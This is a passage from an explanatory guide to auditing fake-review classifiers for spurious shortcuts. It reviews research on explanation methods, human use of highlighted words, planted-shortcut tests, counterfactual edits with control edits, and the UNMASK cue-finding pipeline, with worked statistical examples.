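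Ribeiro and colleagues' example of the word "Posting" shows that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, but that word was common, easy to display in a list and obviously irrelevant to religion. A shortcut in a review classifier might be rare, spread over the whole text or easy to mistake for a sensible reason.

### Models with a planted shortcut

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations on models with faults they had created. They used hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

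To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they computed a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many the model now assigned to that class:

spurious score = P( model predicts the marked class with the signal | it did not without the signal )

A model counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class.

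They then tried three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, produced heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image. A concept method called TCAV measured how sensitive a model's output was to concepts the researchers had defined with example images. The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on a decision.

For the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with an index on which identical images score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

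| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The shortcut model's heatmap for a tagged image, and an ideal one that marks only the tag | The method finds the tag when it is there |
| Cause for concern | The shortcut model's and the clean model's heatmaps for an untagged image | The heatmap gives no warning |
| False alarm | The shortcut model's and the clean model's heatmaps for a tagged image | The clean model looks as faulty as the other |
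| False alarm against the ideal | The clean model's heatmap for a tagged image, and the one that marks only the tag | The method blames a tag that the model ignores |

The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
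| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation (positive gradients only) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the image contained one, but they also marked it, to a lesser degree, for models that did not use it. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most likely to mark it when the model did not use it. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

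Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal a signal unknown to the user. The cause-for-concern values support this only indirectly. Three of the four are below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ on untagged images. But an engineer who audits a single model has no clean model to compare it with, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

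The blurred background was harder to detect. The attribution methods did poorly on it by every measure, and TCAV missed it even when the researchers tested specifically for blur. TCAV did find the tag and the stripes when they tested for those, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But they could not distinguish the shortcut models from the clean ones using only its scores for medical concepts, such as the wrist. The ranking of training images worked if the image under examination had a tag, because the most influential training images then tended to have one too, but someone had to know to choose a tagged image.

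Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
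| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty model. Some of the hesitation was unrelated to the fault, since people who saw influential training images also gave the clean model a median rating of 3. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model.

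### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret. In a simple task with pictures of hearts and ovals, they replaced the heatmaps with random noise, which scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. The measures also use different scales for different families of explanation, so they can't show whether heatmaps work better than, say, TCAV.

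Their alternative gives the reader's job to a second classifier, which looks at an explanation and decides whether it came from a model with a shortcut. For each planted signal, they:

1. trained 100 models on images with the signal in one class and 100 on clean images, each from a different random start;
2. used 70 models of each kind to produce explanations, and trained the second classifier to tell the two sets apart;
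3. tested that classifier on explanations of new images by the other 30 models of each kind.

The second classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The idea comes from information theory. When both kinds of model are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, the measure that Mukherjee and colleagues applied to filtered and unfiltered reviews. If shortcut models and clean models produce the same explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only toss a coin. Real classifiers usually fall short of the theoretical limit, which is why the score uses accuracy instead.

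The experiment used two sets of computer-drawn shapes, one flat (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes). Each cell lists the dSprites score first.

| Planted signal | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

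Every score is above 0.5. With the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps identified the faulty models almost every time, even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes the signal had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person. They conclude that explanations often contain much information about shortcuts in a form people can't perceive.

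This is a fair correction to the claim that explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to discover a shortcut nobody suspected. The second classifier learned from 70 models with a known fault, and somebody had to know the signal to build them. Each score also comes from training and testing on the same signal, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a different one.

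### From images to reviews

Neither experiment used text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment that tested several attribution methods on text classifiers. According to Adebayo and colleagues, it found that how well a method worked depended on the task, the spurious signal and other properties of the dataset. An auditor therefore can't assume that the method that did best on another kind of text will do best on hotel reviews.

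Some of the image results probably carry over to reviews better than others. The hospital tag resembles the word "Chicago", because each is in one place that an explanation can mark. The blurred background is more like a review's length or general tone, because none of these is in a single place. The false-alarm values carry over least, because they measure how alike two pictures look, which doesn't apply to a list of six words.

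Adebayo and colleagues' advice about which inputs to explain applies to text. To confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, they recommend taking inputs that contain the signal and explaining the model's score for the class associated with it. In a review audit where the signal is the word "Chicago", that means explaining the fraud score of reviews that contain the word. An auditor who reads only explanations of New York reviews will probably learn nothing about how the model uses "Chicago".

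### When LIME gives different answers

LIME deletes words at random, so its list of influential words for the same review can vary from run to run. An auditor who runs it only once may miss a shortcut that another run would have shown.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* by running LIME 100 times on the same document and counting how often each word appeared in the explanation. One of their classifiers distinguished newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, all 100 runs produced the same three words. With a classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism, different runs could produce different words for the same post.

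An auditor can do the same with a sample of, say, 50 reviews, since stability varies from one document to the next. For each review, the auditor changes only the random seed and records three things:

- **Selection frequency.** This is the share of runs in which a word makes the list. A word that appears in 52 of 100 runs is little better than a coin toss for anyone who reads a single explanation.
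- **Overlap.** For two runs, this is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. Two six-word lists that share four words have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5. The average over all pairs of runs gives one figure for the review.
- **Spread of the coefficients.** This is the standard deviation of a word's coefficient across runs. The auditor should compute it with a fixed list of words, so that a word has a coefficient in every run.

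The coefficients help show whether variation between runs is harmless or serious. If "luxury" and "spa" contribute almost equally, either may rank sixth in a given run, and neither result is misleading. But if "Chicago" counts towards fraud in some runs and against it in others, the auditor can't use the explanation until they increase the number of altered copies.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues created data with eight features and divided it into six regions, each with a different set of three features that determined the label. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions and missed those that determined the label locally. In one region, more runs with the original setting would have kept giving the wrong features, but LIME found the right ones when the researchers kept its samples ten times closer to the case being explained.

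An explanation can also reveal a shortcut that readers mistake for a good reason, as may have happened with the cryptography post. LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" all 100 times, and Zhang and colleagues, who were writing about untrustworthy explanations, describe them as relevant words that make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so those two words probably identify messages from or about one frequent poster. Ribeiro and colleagues had already found a newsgroup classifier that used the names of frequent posters. If this classifier did the same, LIME exposed the shortcut every time and Zhang and colleagues did not recognize it.

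### What readers do with highlighted words

Three studies gave people explanations of classifiers trained on the Chicago hotel reviews. All three measured how well people then recognised fake reviews, which is a different skill from finding faults in the classifier. They still show how readers use highlighted words.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) used the full collection of 1,600 positive and negative reviews. A linear classifier trained on 80% of them classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Mechanical Turk workers, 80 in each condition, then judged 20 of those 320 reviews each, after three practice reviews.

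| What the workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The classifier's decision | 61.9% |
| The decision and two similar training reviews, one fake and one genuine | 69.7% |
| The decision and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The decision and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in the review, without showing whether each word counted toward "fake" or "genuine". Shown without the classifier's decision, they helped only slightly. Lai and Tan think even this small gain may have come from the practice reviews. One worker noticed that the fake example was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same words in other reviews.

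When workers also saw the decision, the highlights mainly made them agree with it more often. They followed 78.7% of the classifier's decisions with real highlights and 73.4% when Lai and Tan highlighted words at random. Even random highlights raised agreement above the level for the decision alone. A person who follows 78.7% of the decisions without any idea which are right would achieve an accuracy of

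0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

The workers' actual accuracy was 72.5%, and indiscriminate agreement with a classifier that was usually right can explain nearly all of it. Lai and Tan tested in five conditions whether workers followed the classifier's correct decisions more often than its wrong ones. They did so significantly more often in only two, which included the condition with random highlights but not the one with real highlights.

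A smaller study had more worrying results. In *Can You Distinguish Truthful from Fake Reviews?*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2021) asked 24 people to judge ten reviews from the same collection, first alone and then with a tool based on the language model BERT. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 54%. The tool was right about seven of the ten reviews, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. These figures imply that participants agreed with more than 90% of its wrong decisions but only about 74% of its right ones. The tool made only three wrong decisions, so this pattern may be peculiar to those reviews.

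Participants in that study also rated how much each part of the tool influenced them, from 1 to 5. The probability scored 3.91 and the highlighted words 1.87. Kim and colleagues observe that the highlights fell on words such as "Chicago" and "morning", which did not help people understand the model's reasoning. For an auditor, though, a highlight on "Chicago" would have been the most useful part of the display, because it suggests that the classifier may be relying on a shortcut.

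### Teaching people the classifier's cues

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people what the classifier had learned before asking them to judge reviews. Some participants read a list of rules from earlier research, for example that fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation. Others worked through ten training reviews with the important words in red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one. Another version included both the rules and the training reviews.

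They first watched 16 engineering students use the tutorials. Of the 12 who saw example reviews, seven just memorised words or matched patterns, and one recited that "My husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive. All 12 were confused about why the words suggested a review was genuine or deceptive, and made up reasons to help themselves remember. When a cue made no sense to them, they justified it instead of concluding that the classifier might be wrong, which is the opposite of what an audit needs.

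Three online experiments followed, with 480 participants each. In the first, participants took one of the tutorials or none, then judged new reviews without help. Accuracy was about 60% after every tutorial. This was higher than with no tutorial, but the difference was statistically significant only for the rules and for randomly chosen examples. Nearly three-quarters of the people who took a tutorial called it useful. For the combined tutorial the figure was 90%, although it didn't improve accuracy more than the others did.

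In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and most also had help while they judged. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the classifier's decision did not improve it significantly. One likely reason is that readers can often guess the decision by checking whether red or green dominates. Of the 320 participants who had coloured highlights, 26 did better than the classifier on their 20 reviews.

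In the third experiment, a linear classifier that was 86.3% accurate was more helpful to learn from than a BERT model that was 90.9% accurate. People did best with highlights from the linear classifier's weights, worse with LIME explanations of BERT, and worst with highlights from BERT's attention values, which don't show whether a word counts towards "fake" or "genuine". A tutorial helped in all three cases.

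### Combining independent judgments

A person who sees the classifier's decision before making their own is no longer an independent check on it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and a machine each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the machine's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with data from earlier studies, including the one by Lai and Tan.

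Across ten datasets, the procedure was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the machine's advice. Against advice that came with an explanation, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three, all on the hotel reviews.

A short calculation shows why. If p is a person's accuracy, q is the machine's, and their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

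pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The others cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With p = 0.511 and q = 0.87, the result is 69.6%, below the 72.5% that workers achieved with the decision and highlights. The first person and the machine would disagree in 49% of cases, the same rate that Berger and colleagues report. In those cases, a second person who is right only 51.1% of the time would reject almost half of the machine's correct answers.

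For hotel reviews, then, people add very little information independent of the classifier. Teaching them its cues might raise p, but it would also make their errors more like the classifier's. If the tie-breaker and the classifier have both learned to treat "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, they will make the same mistake about an honest review that names the city.

### Why better human accuracy does not vindicate the cues

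The hotel studies can't show that a classifier's cues have something to do with fraud, even if seeing the cues helps people recognise fakes, because the reviews that people judged came from the same collection as the reviews that trained the classifier. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the fakes in both cases, so anything that identifies those workers helps a person as much as it helps a classifier.

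In the invented example used earlier, 60% of fakes and 25% of genuine reviews name Chicago. A person who labelled reviews as fake whenever they named Chicago, and as genuine otherwise, would be right 67.5% of the time. That is much better than 51.1% and close to what participants achieved with coloured highlights. Where fraudsters and guests name the city equally often, the rule would fail for a person as it does for a classifier, and the person would accuse honest guests with more confidence than before.

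Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their tutorials could contain both real insights and spurious patterns, and they hoped that people would recognise and correct the spurious ones. Their example is a review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago only as a comparison. But they divided the reviews into training and test sets at random, so participants never saw a review of a hotel in another city where relying on the mention of Chicago would have lowered their scores. The study therefore did not measure whether readers can find a bad cue when there is one, which an audit has to measure.

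### The planted-shortcut test

An auditor can test an explanation method on a classifier with a known fault before trusting it on the real classifier. This test adapts the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues to reviews, and the audit's own readers replace the original participants.

1. **Choose the plants.** A colleague who will not read the explanations picks several cues of different kinds and keeps them secret. One could be a word, planted by adding "We arrived on a Tuesday" to some reviews. Another could be short length, planted by cutting sentences. A classifier that uses behaviour also needs a plant there, such as posting times that end in an even minute.
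2. **Train a faulty model and a clean twin for each plant.** For the faulty model, the colleague might add the sentence to 60% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine reviews. For the twin, the colleague adds it to 40% of each, so that it is just as common but carries no information. Everything else about the training stays the same as for the real classifier.
3. **Check that the fault exists.** The colleague takes reviews without the sentence that the model calls genuine, adds the sentence, and counts how many the model now calls fake. The faulty model should change its decision far more often than the twin does.
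4. **Explain decisions in the usual way.** The method, its settings and the rule for choosing reviews must be the ones planned for the real audit. Picking out reviews that contain "Tuesday" would test confirmation instead of discovery.
5. **Give the explanations to readers.** Each reader sees one model, without knowing whether it is faulty, and lists the cues that deserve investigation. Other readers see the same reviews and decisions without explanations, to show what the explanations add.
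6. **Count the successes and the false alarms.** A success is a reader of the faulty model who names the plant. A false alarm is a reader of the clean twin who names it.

The threshold in the third step needs some thought, because Adebayo and colleagues required a score of 0.85 for a signal that separated the classes much more cleanly than a 60% and 20% split does. This weaker cue has an odds ratio of 6, so a linear model would give it a weight of about 1.8 if it were unrelated to the other cues. That is enough to change the decision only for reviews that already score above 0.14. The colleague can strengthen the planted cue if it has too little effect, but a very strong one makes the test too easy.

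Here is an invented result with 20 readers for each model:

| Plant | Readers who named it, faulty model | Readers who named it, clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Short length | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

These figures show how much reassurance the auditor can take from an explanation in which a reader finds nothing wrong. Suppose the auditor thinks it as likely as not that the real classifier has a one-word shortcut of similar strength, and a reader reports no such word. The odds change by a factor of

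(1 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.35

so the probability of a shortcut falls from 50% to about 26%. For length, the factor is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, and the probability falls only to 48%. The reader's failure to mention length would therefore be almost worthless as evidence, and the auditor should rely on a length-only model and on editing reviews instead. Twenty readers give only a rough estimate, since 14 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 46% and 88%.

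If the method passes, the auditor discards the planted models and applies the method to the real classifier with the same settings, number of reviews and instructions to readers. The classifier may not use every cue that the readers name, because an explanation can mark a cue that the model ignores. The auditor can find out whether the classifier uses a cue by changing it in real reviews and measuring the effect on the score.

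## Editing reviews to test whether the model uses a cue

An auditor can test whether a classifier uses a cue by changing only that cue in a review and running the classifier again. In the invented linear model, replacing "Chicago" with "Denver" in "My husband photographed Chicago from the bathroom window" lowers the fraud score from 0.71 to 0.50. Only the city differed between the two runs, so changing it caused the drop.

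Counts and attributions can't show that the model uses a cue. Counts can reveal a link between "Chicago" and fake reviews in the training data, but the model may have ignored it. Attributions are computed from the model, but the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested marked hospital tags even for models that did not use them. LIME does alter the text, but it deletes words at random, and a model can give odd predictions on fragments that no customer would write.

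### A quick screen on genuine reviews

Good edits take time, so it makes sense to start with a comparison that needs no edits. The auditor takes genuine reviews that were not in the training data and compares how often the model flags those with the cue and those without it. The comparison uses only genuine reviews because every flag on them is a mistake. If fake reviews were included, and reviews naming Chicago were more often fake, even a perfect classifier would flag those reviews more often.

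Suppose 100 of 400 genuine reviews name Chicago. The model flags 30 of those 100 and 45 of the other 300, which is 30% compared with 15%. The two-proportion z-statistic measures whether chance could explain the gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the flag rate for the two groups combined, 75/400 or 0.1875. The result is 0.15 / 0.045, or about 3.3. If the city did not affect the flag rate, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about four times in 10,000.

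The gap is therefore probably real, but the model may be reacting to something else in those reviews. Suppose it ignores "Chicago" and reacts to "hotel", which often appears beside it. The same 400 reviews could then divide like this:

| | Contains "hotel" | Does not contain "hotel" |
|---|---|---|
| Names Chicago | 27 of 60 flagged (45%) | 3 of 40 flagged (7.5%) |
| Does not name Chicago | 27 of 60 flagged (45%) | 18 of 240 flagged (7.5%) |

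Within each column, the city makes no difference. The overall gap arises because 60% of the reviews that name Chicago contain "hotel", compared with 20% of the others. An auditor who suspects "hotel" can split the reviews this way, but can't do so for every property that might accompany a city name.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with reward models, which score language models' answers. If the negative answers in a test set happen to contain more typos than the positive ones, the difference between their average scores also includes the effect of typos. The comparison could then suggest that tone strongly affects the scores even when it has no effect.

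Confounding can also hide a shortcut. Guests who name the city may also tend to mention the floor and the bathroom, which count towards "genuine". The two flag rates could then be equal even though the city name raises every score. A cue that shows no difference in flag rates but ranks high in the attributions is still worth testing with edits.

### Writing the edits

A counterfactual edit removes or adds one cue and leaves the correct label unchanged. The invented review of the Lakeview Chicago names the city twice. The auditor could replace both mentions with "Denver" or remove the city by writing "the Lakeview" and "the best pancakes in town".

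Replacing "Chicago" with "Denver" tests only whether the model reacts to Chicago in particular. If it reacts to any city name, the score will stay the same, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the cue. Removing the name would reveal a reaction either to "Chicago" or to city names in general. Making both edits lets the auditor tell these apart.

The auditor can also add "in Chicago" to reviews that lack it. Reber and colleagues warn that the average effect of removing an attribute from texts that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to texts that don't. Removing the phrase shows how much the cue hurts guests who already name the city, while adding it shows what would happen to other guests if they named it.

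A program can swap a word, but changing the tone of a review takes a person or a language model, and either may change more than intended. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model judges each rewrite and a program runs five checks. For edits to a person's gender, the program confirms that:

- the text has changed;
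- no word for a profession remains;
- the gender markers match the intended edit;
- the word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original;
- the rewrite introduces no title from a list of banned substitutes.

Most of these checks also apply to edits of the city name. The banned substitutes would include "Windy City", "Michigan Avenue" and "O'Hare", which identify Chicago without naming it. The limits on length are too loose here, because a 100-word review could lose 25 words, and a classifier that uses length might change its prediction for that reason alone. For a one-word edit, the auditor can limit the change in length to a word or two.

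### Edits that leave the correct label alone

It is harder to check that the correct label is unchanged. In many tasks, readers can label the edited text again. *CEBaB* (2022) is a collection of restaurant reviews in which people changed one aspect of a review at a time. When "The food was average, but the service was terrible" became "The food was above average, but the service was terrible", the majority rating rose from two stars to three. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), the editors expanded 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one.

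Whether an edited review is fake depends on who wrote it and why, so a reader can't determine this by rereading the text. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) contrasts fake reviews with fake news, which can be checked against an objective truth.

Changing a review's wording does not change its label, but it can change evidence that a careful moderator would be right to consider. A model that responds to such a change may be working correctly. An edit is therefore safe only if it leaves unchanged everything that the designers' list accepts, or might accept, as a reason for or against suspicion.

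| Edit | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "in Chicago" becomes "in town" | Yes | The city name must not matter |
| "my husband" becomes "my sister" | Yes | Guests travel with all sorts of people |
| An exclamation mark becomes a full stop | Yes | Punctuation must not matter |
| A new sentence describes the bathroom | No | Concrete detail may be evidence of a stay |
| The date of the stay changes | Only if it fits the account's other reviews | Two cities on one night would be a real contradiction |

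Swapping the city is safe because one ordinary word should rarely change anyone's verdict. Naveed and colleagues point out that human-written and machine-generated reviews often share the same vocabulary. But the auditor has to swap landmarks along with the city. If the classifier's input also identifies the hotel, a mention of Denver on a Chicago hotel's page is a real discrepancy, so it is better to remove the city than to swap it.

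Adding "The bathroom on the ninth floor was small" is riskier. If the designers accept concrete detail as a sign of a real stay, the score should fall. But *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey of research on deception, notes that fake reviews by experts can be highly informative and descriptive. A lower score would show that the model uses detail, but the designers would still have to decide whether it should. The sentence is also made up, so the auditor would be adding a false claim to an honest review.

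### Measuring the paired shift

For each review i, the auditor subtracts the original log-odds from the edited log-odds:

dᵢ = z(edited review i) − z(original review i)

The mean of these differences is the mean paired shift. Its 95% confidence interval is

mean ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of reviews, and t is close to 2 unless n is small.

Suppose the auditor removes the city from the 100 genuine reviews that name it, and the log-odds fall by 0.70 on average. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 0.10 and the 95% interval for the average change is −0.90 to −0.50. Comparing each review with its edited version is much more precise than comparing different reviews. If log-odds vary between reviews with a standard deviation of 2.0, a comparison of 100 reviews that name the city with 100 others would have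 a standard error of 0.28.

The auditor should also count the decisions that change. Suppose 13 of the 30 flagged reviews fall below the threshold after the edit and none of the other 70 rises above it. The flag rate then drops from 30% to 17%, which accounts for most of the gap found in the screen. If the model had been reacting to "hotel" instead, all 30 reviews would have stayed flagged.

If the interval for the shift includes zero, the model may still use the cue. An interval from −0.60 to +0.10, for example, is compatible with both a large effect and no effect, so the auditor needs to test more edits. To conclude that any effect of the cue is harmless, the auditor should decide beforehand on the largest shift that would be harmless, such as 0.20, and check that the whole interval lies between −0.20 and +0.20.

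### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

Some models change some of their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase test, the result of the gender swap would have looked like clear evidence of bias.

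Yang and colleagues recommend a control edit that preserves the meaning and changes about the same share of the text as the target edit. For each text, the auditor subtracts the size of the control's effect from the size of the target edit's effect, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical decisions, only five of 120 tests reached statistical significance. The method still found clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

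Yang and colleagues also found that measures based on probabilities detect effects much better than counts of changed answers. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change in the model's output, but it doesn't change the answer if the threshold is 0.5.

In a hotel review, a control edit could replace "pancakes" with "waffles". Suppose the city edit moves the log-odds by 0.85 on average, ignoring direction, and the pancake edit moves them by 0.25. The difference of 0.60 is evidence that the city affects the classifier more than an ordinary word does. The auditor should use several control words, since "waffles" might itself be a cue.

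Another problem is that language models often fix typos when they write the edits. Reber and colleagues correct for this by having the language model rewrite the text twice, first removing the attribute and then putting it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

Suppose a carelessly typed review has log-odds of 0.9. A language model removes the city and tidies the spelling, and the log-odds fall to −0.4. It then puts the city back, and they rise to 0.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give the city an effect of 1.3. Comparing the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling, gives 0.9, because the other 0.4 came from tidying the text.

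This correction works if the side effects are equally likely in both directions and don't interact with the attribute. It would fail if the language model added details about the room every time it put the city back. A program that replaces only the city name avoids the problem.

### How UNMASK finds and verifies cues

Ravuru and Srivastava's program UNMASK, published in August 2026, automates the whole sequence from the search for suspicious cues to the edits. They tested it mainly on sentence pairs from MultiNLI. The first five steps look for cues in the data:

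1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. For each pattern it writes a yes-or-no rule in code, such as whether the second sentence contains "no" or "never". This produced 625 rules.
2. The program removes duplicates, which left 395.
3. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each rule with its description and its results on real examples. GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After this step, 301 rules remained.
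4. The program merges similar rules that apply to mostly the same examples, leaving 172.
5. It tests whether each rule is linked to a label, using false-discovery control and a minimum odds ratio of 1.5, and repeats the test on data it had held back. It then keeps the ten rules with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

The other three steps examine a trained model:

6. The program runs the screen described above. Among examples whose correct label differs from the one tied to the cue, it checks whether the model predicts the tied label more often when the cue is present.
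7. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. The rule checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without knowing the expected answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
8. The program computes the mean paired shift in the probability of the label tied to the cue. It counts the cue as used if removal lowers that probability by more than three percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

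A full run on the sentence pairs cost about $9.54 in fees for the language models. These are some of the results:

| Cue | Tied label | Mean shift in BERT, in points | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
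| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | −7.4 | No | No |

All ten cues passed the screen on both models, but the edits confirmed that BERT used only nine of them and RoBERTa only six. An auditor who had stopped at the screen would have concluded that RoBERTa used the other four as well.

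Neither model seemed to use the last cue in the table, the one with the odds ratio of 10.01. But Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 usable pairs for it, and its average effect on BERT was larger than that of some confirmed cues. They calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, and that about 80 pairs would have raised that to 80%. So the result doesn't prove that the two models ignore the cue.

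### What the edits changed

In the original second sentence of one published edit, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" how to build it. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the construction style is "unknown". The edit removed four cues at once, and UNMASK attributes the entire shift to each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the shift as an upper bound on what any one cue contributes.

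The edited sentence also still contains a negation. It passed the check because the rule's list of negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot". If a model reacts to negation in general, this edit would understate the effect. An auditor would make the same mistake by removing "Chicago" from a review but leaving "the Windy City".

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the original label was still correct for 94 of them (45 of 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 online comments). If one edit in ten makes the original label wrong, as with the sentence pairs, even a perfect model's average probability for that label could fall by up to ten points, which is more than the effect of several confirmed cues.

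The five errors were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and on a lenient reading all 50 labels were still correct. The edits for three cues also moved RoBERTa by less than three points but moved BERT by 6.7 to 10.1. Changed labels are therefore unlikely to explain BERT's shifts on those cues.

In each collection of film reviews, UNMASK found ten words or groups of words strongly linked to positive or negative opinions. It had enough examples to test five in one collection and eight in the other, and it confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "terrible" express the opinion that the task measures. If an edit replaces "terrible" with another negative expression, a sound model should still classify the review as negative. The result therefore shows that BERT does not depend on those particular words, but it may still use words of praise and blame.

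The online comments came from a toxic-language detection task. UNMASK confirmed that both models used all ten cues, including mentions of religion and race. The largest shift, 66.8 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Most people would accept an insult as a reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model uses a cue, but the designers still have to decide whether the model should be allowed to use it.

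Ravuru and Srivastava did not test UNMASK on fake reviews. For reviews, the step in which Qwen3-32B works out the correct label would have to change. A language model can judge whether two sentences contradict each other, but it can't tell from the text whether a guest really stayed at a hotel. An auditor could instead use only edits that the designers have agreed are safe.

UNMASK can also find only cues that can be written as yes-or-no rules, such as "contains Chicago", "has fewer than 50 words" or "has more than three exclamation marks". It would miss a general resemblance to the writing of paid workers, which may be the most important confound in the Chicago reviews.

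### Contrast sets

Researchers edited test examples by hand before language models could do it well. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised texts so that a different label applied. In that work, a model trained on 500,000 sentence pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs but 54.3% on pairs with a revised first sentence.

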